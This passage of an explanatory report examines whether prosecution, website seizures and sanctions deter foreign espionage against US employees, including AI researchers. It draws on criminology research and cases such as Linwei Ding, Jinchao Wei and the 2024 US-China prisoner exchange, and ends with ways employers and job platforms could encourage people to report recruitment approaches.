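Most of the public cases involve China, but watching employees of Chinese origin more closely than others would be unfair to nearly all of them and a poor way to find spies. Federal employment law also forbids most discrimination by national origin. Mallory, Ron Hansen, Glenn Shriver and John Rogers were not born in China, and Abouammo worked for a different country. All five had access, or the prospect of it, and were willing to take money or favors from a foreign contact.

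Recruiters often seek out employees with family or professional ties to China, so these employees particularly need their employer's trust. Ji Chaoqun bought background reports on scientists, most of whom were born in China or Taiwan. An employee who expects to lose her job for reporting a strange message will probably delete it, and the company will lose both the warning and the evidence.

Export controls can make the problem worse because they apply by nationality. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California can count as exporting it to that person's country. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic covered the company's foreign employees in the United States. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted them from the restriction on Mythos. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned other companies that they could face the same difficulty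 if foreign employees or contractors used a controlled model, even through an internal tool. An employer may have to follow such a rule, but a license requirement is not evidence that any employee is disloyal.

Companies can avoid much of this by reacting to conduct, such as an unusually large download or an undisclosed payment, and applying the same rules to everyone. This also produces better evidence. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Google and prosecutors had decided to target him. A company can answer that accusation more easily if it can show that it would have investigated any employee who made the same download.

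## Whether prosecution deters approaches

After a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing AI secrets in January 2026, Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, said the jurors had "delivered a clear message" that such theft would not go unpunished, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). Prosecutors make similar statements after most espionage convictions. But punishment deters only people who know about it and think it likely and serious enough to outweigh the reward. It probably works better if it comes soon. The threat of prosecution is therefore much weaker for a handler in Shanghai than for an engineer in California.

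### Certainty, severity and delay

Cesare Beccaria, an Italian jurist, argued in 1764 that a punishment people are sure to receive restrains them better than a harsher one they hope to escape. Modern research mostly supports him. In a review of that research, "Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century" (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters much more crime.

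One reason may be that people tend to care less about a year in prison the further away it is. A 10 percent chance of ten years and a 50 percent chance of two years both average 12 months. But suppose someone gives each year of a sentence a fifth less weight than the year before. Ten years then count as about four and a half in his decision, and two years as 1.8. Once he allows for the chance of being caught, the shorter, likelier sentence weighs about twice as much as the longer one. Doubling the ten years to 20 would only raise the four and a half to about five.

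The evidence on the speed of punishment is more mixed. In an early trial in Hawaii, judges jailed probationers for a few days after every violation, and drug use fell sharply. A later trial in four mainland counties found no overall reduction in reoffending.

Prosecution can deter people only if they know the risk. For a 2005 study, Gary Kleck and colleagues interviewed 1,500 residents of large urban counties and found almost no connection between how local courts punished crime and how residents thought the courts punished it. Repeated espionage convictions may therefore do little to deter people who don't follow news about spies.

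Most of this research concerns crimes such as theft, assault and drunk driving, so it applies only partly to espionage. Selling secrets usually takes months of planning, and the seller often has a career and a pension to lose, which might make him more sensitive to risk than a burglar. But nobody knows how many spies go undetected, and there are too few cases to compare periods of strict and lenient punishment.

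Studies of corporate crime are closer to a company employee's situation. In a 2016 review, Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues found little evidence that punishment alone deterred corporate crime. Results were better when authorities combined measures such as inspections, education and penalties.

Nagin's emphasis on being caught probably applies to spies. Once US prosecutors bring an espionage suspect to court, they usually convict him of some offense, so the chance of detection has much more room to increase than the chance of conviction.

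### Handlers and the 2024 prisoner exchange

A handler who stays in China runs almost no risk of prison. Yanjun Xu was the first Chinese spy extradited to the United States, according to Radio Free Asia's *Beijing tests bilateral waters with US prisoner exchange* (2024), and he was extradited only because he agreed to meet his target in Europe.

Even Xu served only about a third of his 20-year sentence. On November 22, 2024, President Joe Biden granted clemency to Xu, Ji Chaoqun and Shanlin Jin, a Chinese citizen in a child pornography case, according to Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich's *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies* (2024). In exchange, China freed three Americans, Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung. The United States returned four people in all, according to Tucker, Madhani and Lee's *China releases 3 Americans imprisoned for years as US returns 4 people* (2024).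 The first reports naming Xu relied on unnamed officials, but VOA found that prison records already listed him as "not in federal custody".

Since the exchange, Chinese officers have less reason to fear a long sentence, because they can expect their government to bargain for them. Xu still spent more than six and a half years in custody, which few people would accept as a routine risk of the job. The exchange saved Ji much less time than Xu, because Ji had already served about six years of his eight-year sentence. The release of three American citizens was a good reason for the US government to give up some deterrence.

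Handlers almost certainly know about Xu's case, and the obvious lesson is to avoid countries that might extradite them. They can do that and still recruit. An indictment that publishes an officer's name and photograph can also restrict his travel and make his cover identities harder to use, but an officer who works through LinkedIn under an invented name can tolerate both.

A handler also differs from the offenders in most deterrence research because recruiting and running sources is his job. His employer gains from the secrets and may care more about losing a source than about a charge it can ignore. Prosecution probably affects the employer most by making its operations less productive, for example when an arrest ends years of work on a source.

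The volume of approaches gives little sign that prosecution has discouraged Chinese intelligence. In 2018 William Evanina, then head of the US counterintelligence center, said China had contacted thousands of LinkedIn members, according to The Star's *FBI disables 13 Chinese suspected spying websites targeting US officials* (2026). Five years later MI5 put the number of people approached in Britain at more than 20,000. The figures cover different countries, and the agencies may have become better at noticing approaches. The figures also do not show how many approaches there would have been without prosecutions.

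Go-betweens who enter the United States are easier to arrest and should be easier to deter, but Thomas Pauken knew the FBI was interested in him and still tried to bring a source back to work for his handler. He may have thought that talking to agents protected him, so his case doesn't prove that other go-betweens would also ignore the FBI's interest.

### Seizing the false consultancies

Even when prosecutors cannot reach handlers, they can take away some of the tools handlers use. On June 10, 2026, the FBI seized 13 websites belonging to supposed consultancies, with names such as Rightinfo Consulting and Pulse Wave Global. According to the Justice Department, the FBI's supporting affidavit alleges that the operators began creating the sites in November 2023. The operators allegedly illustrated the sites with AI-generated photographs, used real people's stolen identities, had recruits sign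 confidentiality agreements, and paid for reports in cryptocurrency or from online accounts in invented names.

The legal basis was a conspiracy to commit bribery, identity theft and international money laundering. None of these crimes requires proof that the operators worked for a foreign state. Sending money into the United States to promote bribery or certain other crimes is international money laundering, even if the money came from a lawful source. A payment from abroad for an official's inside information can therefore be laundering, and the government can take property involved in it.

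To get the warrants, agents needed to show probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and they didn't need a defendant. Officials blame Chinese intelligence, but the operators have denied that any foreign government was involved. A jury is unlikely to decide the question soon because officials have publicly named no suspects.

The sites had operated for up to two and a half years before the seizure. They are cheap to replace, since registering an ordinary domain name costs about ten dollars a year. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA officer, said China could use AI to generate tens of thousands of such domains with little effort. He was quoted in a South China Morning Post report, carried by The Star, in which analysts called the seizures "inconsequential".

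Operators may not need to replace a site after it is exposed. In September 2025 the news site Nextgov/FCW reported on research linking a group of sham consulting firms to China. Late that year, someone claiming to work for one of those firms offered a former senior State Department official money for an assessment of US policy on Venezuela, according to Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say*. The recruiter evidently expected the former official not to look up the company, or not to find the report.

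Other sites probably survived the June seizure, because the FBI said at the time that it believed there were more. In November 2026, CNN reported that another consulting website had shared infrastructure with one of the seized domains, according to News Made Clear's *CNN reports possible new website link in FBI inquiry* (2026). This is a useful lead but weak evidence of a common owner, because unrelated customers often rent space on the same servers.

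The FBI's seizure of the sites still had some effect, though it probably did more to warn targets than to frighten handlers. The FBI replaced each site with a notice explaining the seizure, so anyone who followed a link from an old job advertisement would see a warning. A writer who had believed the consultancy was real would then have a strong reason to stop. If she saw the notice and kept sending reports, prosecutors would find it much easier to prove what she knew.

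### Sanctions on Ding's business network

On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding: his company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology; the start-up program MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money for a share; and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The department said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets since January 5, 2023, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

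The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The Treasury added the entities to a list for restrictions short of a full asset freeze. The law behind the sanctions, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, had hardly been used before. The State Department first applied it in February 2026, to a Russian businessman and two companies accused of brokering stolen trade secrets, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

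The State Department can impose sanctions without the proof of foreign benefit that was missing in Ding's trial. It did not have to persuade a jury that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, or that his investors worked for it. This makes sanctions easier to use than an economic espionage charge, but the companies could not contest the evidence at a trial before the sanctions took effect.

The sanctions are more likely to discourage people who finance stolen technology than people who recruit sources. A venture fund that wants American investors now has a reason to ask where a founder got his technology, but an intelligence officer with a fake consultancy has no American investors to lose. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

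### The risk to targets

Targets who live in the United States can be arrested, and no foreign government is likely to bargain for their release. The risk of prison should therefore matter more to them than to a handler, but nobody can say how large that risk is. Most approaches lead to no crime, and investigators do not learn of every crime that follows.

Punishment also comes late. These are approximate times from a target's first contact with a recruiter:

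| Target | First contact | Time until arrest | Time until sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallory | February 2017 | 4 months | 2 years 3 months |
| Wei | February 2022 | 18 months | 3 years 11 months |
| Zhao | August 2021 | 2 years | 2 years 5 months |
| Hansen | Early 2014 | Over 4 years | 5½ years |
| Shriver | 2004 | Nearly 6 years | Over 6 years |

Recruiters often pay within weeks, whereas arrests usually take longer. A target who is paid repeatedly without hearing from the FBI may also come to believe that nobody is watching. Kevin Mallory was arrested unusually quickly, partly because he approached the CIA himself and then showed the FBI his secret phone.

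Sentences can be severe, especially under the Espionage Act, but few targets could predict their own from the public cases. Losing a job or security clearance may be a more immediate concern. That gives employers some power to deter people who still have jobs, but much less over those who have just lost them. Defense One reports that federal layoffs have pushed thousands of government workers and contractors into an uncertain job market, creating opportunities for foreign recruiters.

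Jinchao Wei sold manuals despite knowing more than most targets about the risk. He had received Navy training on foreign recruitment, a friend had advised him to delete the contact, and he had read a Justice Department press release about another sailor convicted of espionage.

Wei's case shows that training and knowledge of another sailor's punishment do not always deter, but it does not show that they usually fail. Sailors who read the same press release and ignore a recruiter's message never appear in court, so the public cases overrepresent people whom warnings did not stop. The Justice Department's account also does not give the date when Wei read the release. If he read it late in the arrangement, he may have thought he was already too involved to report himself.

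Wei may have taken trouble to hide his messages because he feared punishment. Criminologists have noticed that other offenders also respond to risk by taking precautions instead of giving up the crime. A drawback of publicizing prosecutions is that a willing spy can learn from them what to hide.

Wei also underestimated his chance of being caught, because he didn't know the government was watching him. If he had thought he was likely to be caught, a much shorter sentence might have deterred him.

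### People who reported an approach

The best evidence that people respond to warning signs comes from those who contacted the authorities. The FBI found the 13 websites partly by interviewing people who had come forward, according to Tucker's *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China* (2026). Daniel Wierzbicki, the FBI official in charge, said these people had noticed that "something didn't seem right", and some thought it odd to be paid in cryptocurrency or through an unfamiliar online payment system.

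Some of these people had apparently already taken the recruiters' money. Employers would discourage such reports if they treated everyone who accepted a payment as a traitor. Wierzbicki's remarks also suggest that warnings are more useful when they describe specific signs, such as payment in cryptocurrency from a stranger, than when they give a general reminder about spies.

One report can be enough to stop a spy, as happened when Ron Hansen tried to recruit an officer who then reported him. The friend who told Wei to delete the contact gave him sensible advice, but following it would not have alerted the Navy to the approach.

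None of this proves that prosecution causes people to report approaches. They may report out of loyalty, annoyance or fear of losing a clearance. Probably many more people delete a suspicious message and tell nobody, but their number is unknown. In November 2025 the Army's intelligence chief warned more than a million people about fake companies and recruiters. Figures on how many of them then reported an approach would be far more useful than another list of convictions, but the Army did not publish any with the warning.

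### Consequences for technology and AI staff

The operators of the seized websites advertised on several platforms, including Wellfound, a job site for start-ups. They mostly wanted people with security clearances, but the same method would work on an engineer looking for extra income. Reporting a strange client is most useful before the engineer has sent anything confidential. The AI researcher in the earlier example, who wrote four reports, could have gone to the FBI after the second without admitting a crime, provided she had passed on no trade secrets. The recruiter would still have trusted her then, which could have helped the FBI investigate.

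Once the employee had written the third report, which described unpublished training methods, reporting the client could mean confessing to trade secret theft. Prosecutors agreed not to charge the GE engineer David Zheng after he promised to cooperate, but federal law does not guarantee anyone the same treatment. An employee in that position needs a lawyer before talking to investigators.

German law offers a clearer incentive to come forward. A court may reduce or waive the punishment for some kinds of work for a foreign intelligence service if the person voluntarily stops and tells the authorities what they know. American prosecutors could adopt a similar policy for people who come forward before investigators find them. Someone might sell secrets for a year and then claim forgiveness, so the policy would have to exclude people who had knowingly caused serious harm.

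Ding's case gives employees a confusing picture of the risk. The jury found him guilty on every count, but he received less than a year in prison after the judge acquitted him of economic espionage. The Justice Department is appealing that acquittal, ABC News reported in October. Ding also has seven theft convictions, owes restitution and may be deported, and his company is under sanctions. An engineer who knew all this would probably not think the punishment light. But headlines rarely mention these other penalties, so an engineer could conclude that stealing AI secrets leads to only a few months in prison.

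John Rogers's case may discourage people from reporting approaches. A jury acquitted him of the espionage conspiracy, but he was sentenced to 38 months in prison for a false denial to investigators. A nervous employee may decide that any interview is dangerous, although the sensible lesson is to tell the truth or say nothing. Companies can reduce that fear by letting staff take a suspicious message to a security officer who promises not to punish an honest early report. They should not promise immunity from prosecution, which only prosecutors can give.

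Long sentences can still be justified. Someone who betrays the identities of secret sources may deserve one whether or not it deters anyone else, and he cannot easily spy again from prison. The threat of a long sentence also gives a defendant a reason to cooperate, and what he reveals may help investigators catch other people. The best argument for severity may therefore be that it can make detection more likely. This argument depends on the threat, so it does not require judges to lengthen sentences for everyone.

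Longer prison sentences would do little at the stage when most targets are still writing harmless reports, because a writer who thinks her client is a real consultancy has no reason to compare a four-year sentence with an eight-year one. A warning can reach her in time and costs almost nothing. Wei's case suggests that warnings work poorly on people who already suspect the truth and want the money, and a visible risk of being caught matters more to them.

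Job platforms could help with both groups by checking that a company exists before it advertises, and by writing to everyone who applied to a false employer when they remove it. According to Eftimiades, Facebook and X have been taking down fake Chinese websites for years, and a private US company was the first to notice how widely China was using job sites. A platform can act on weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs. This helps when a new website appears every week, but it also means the platform will sometimes remove an honest small consultancy, which should have a quick way to appeal.
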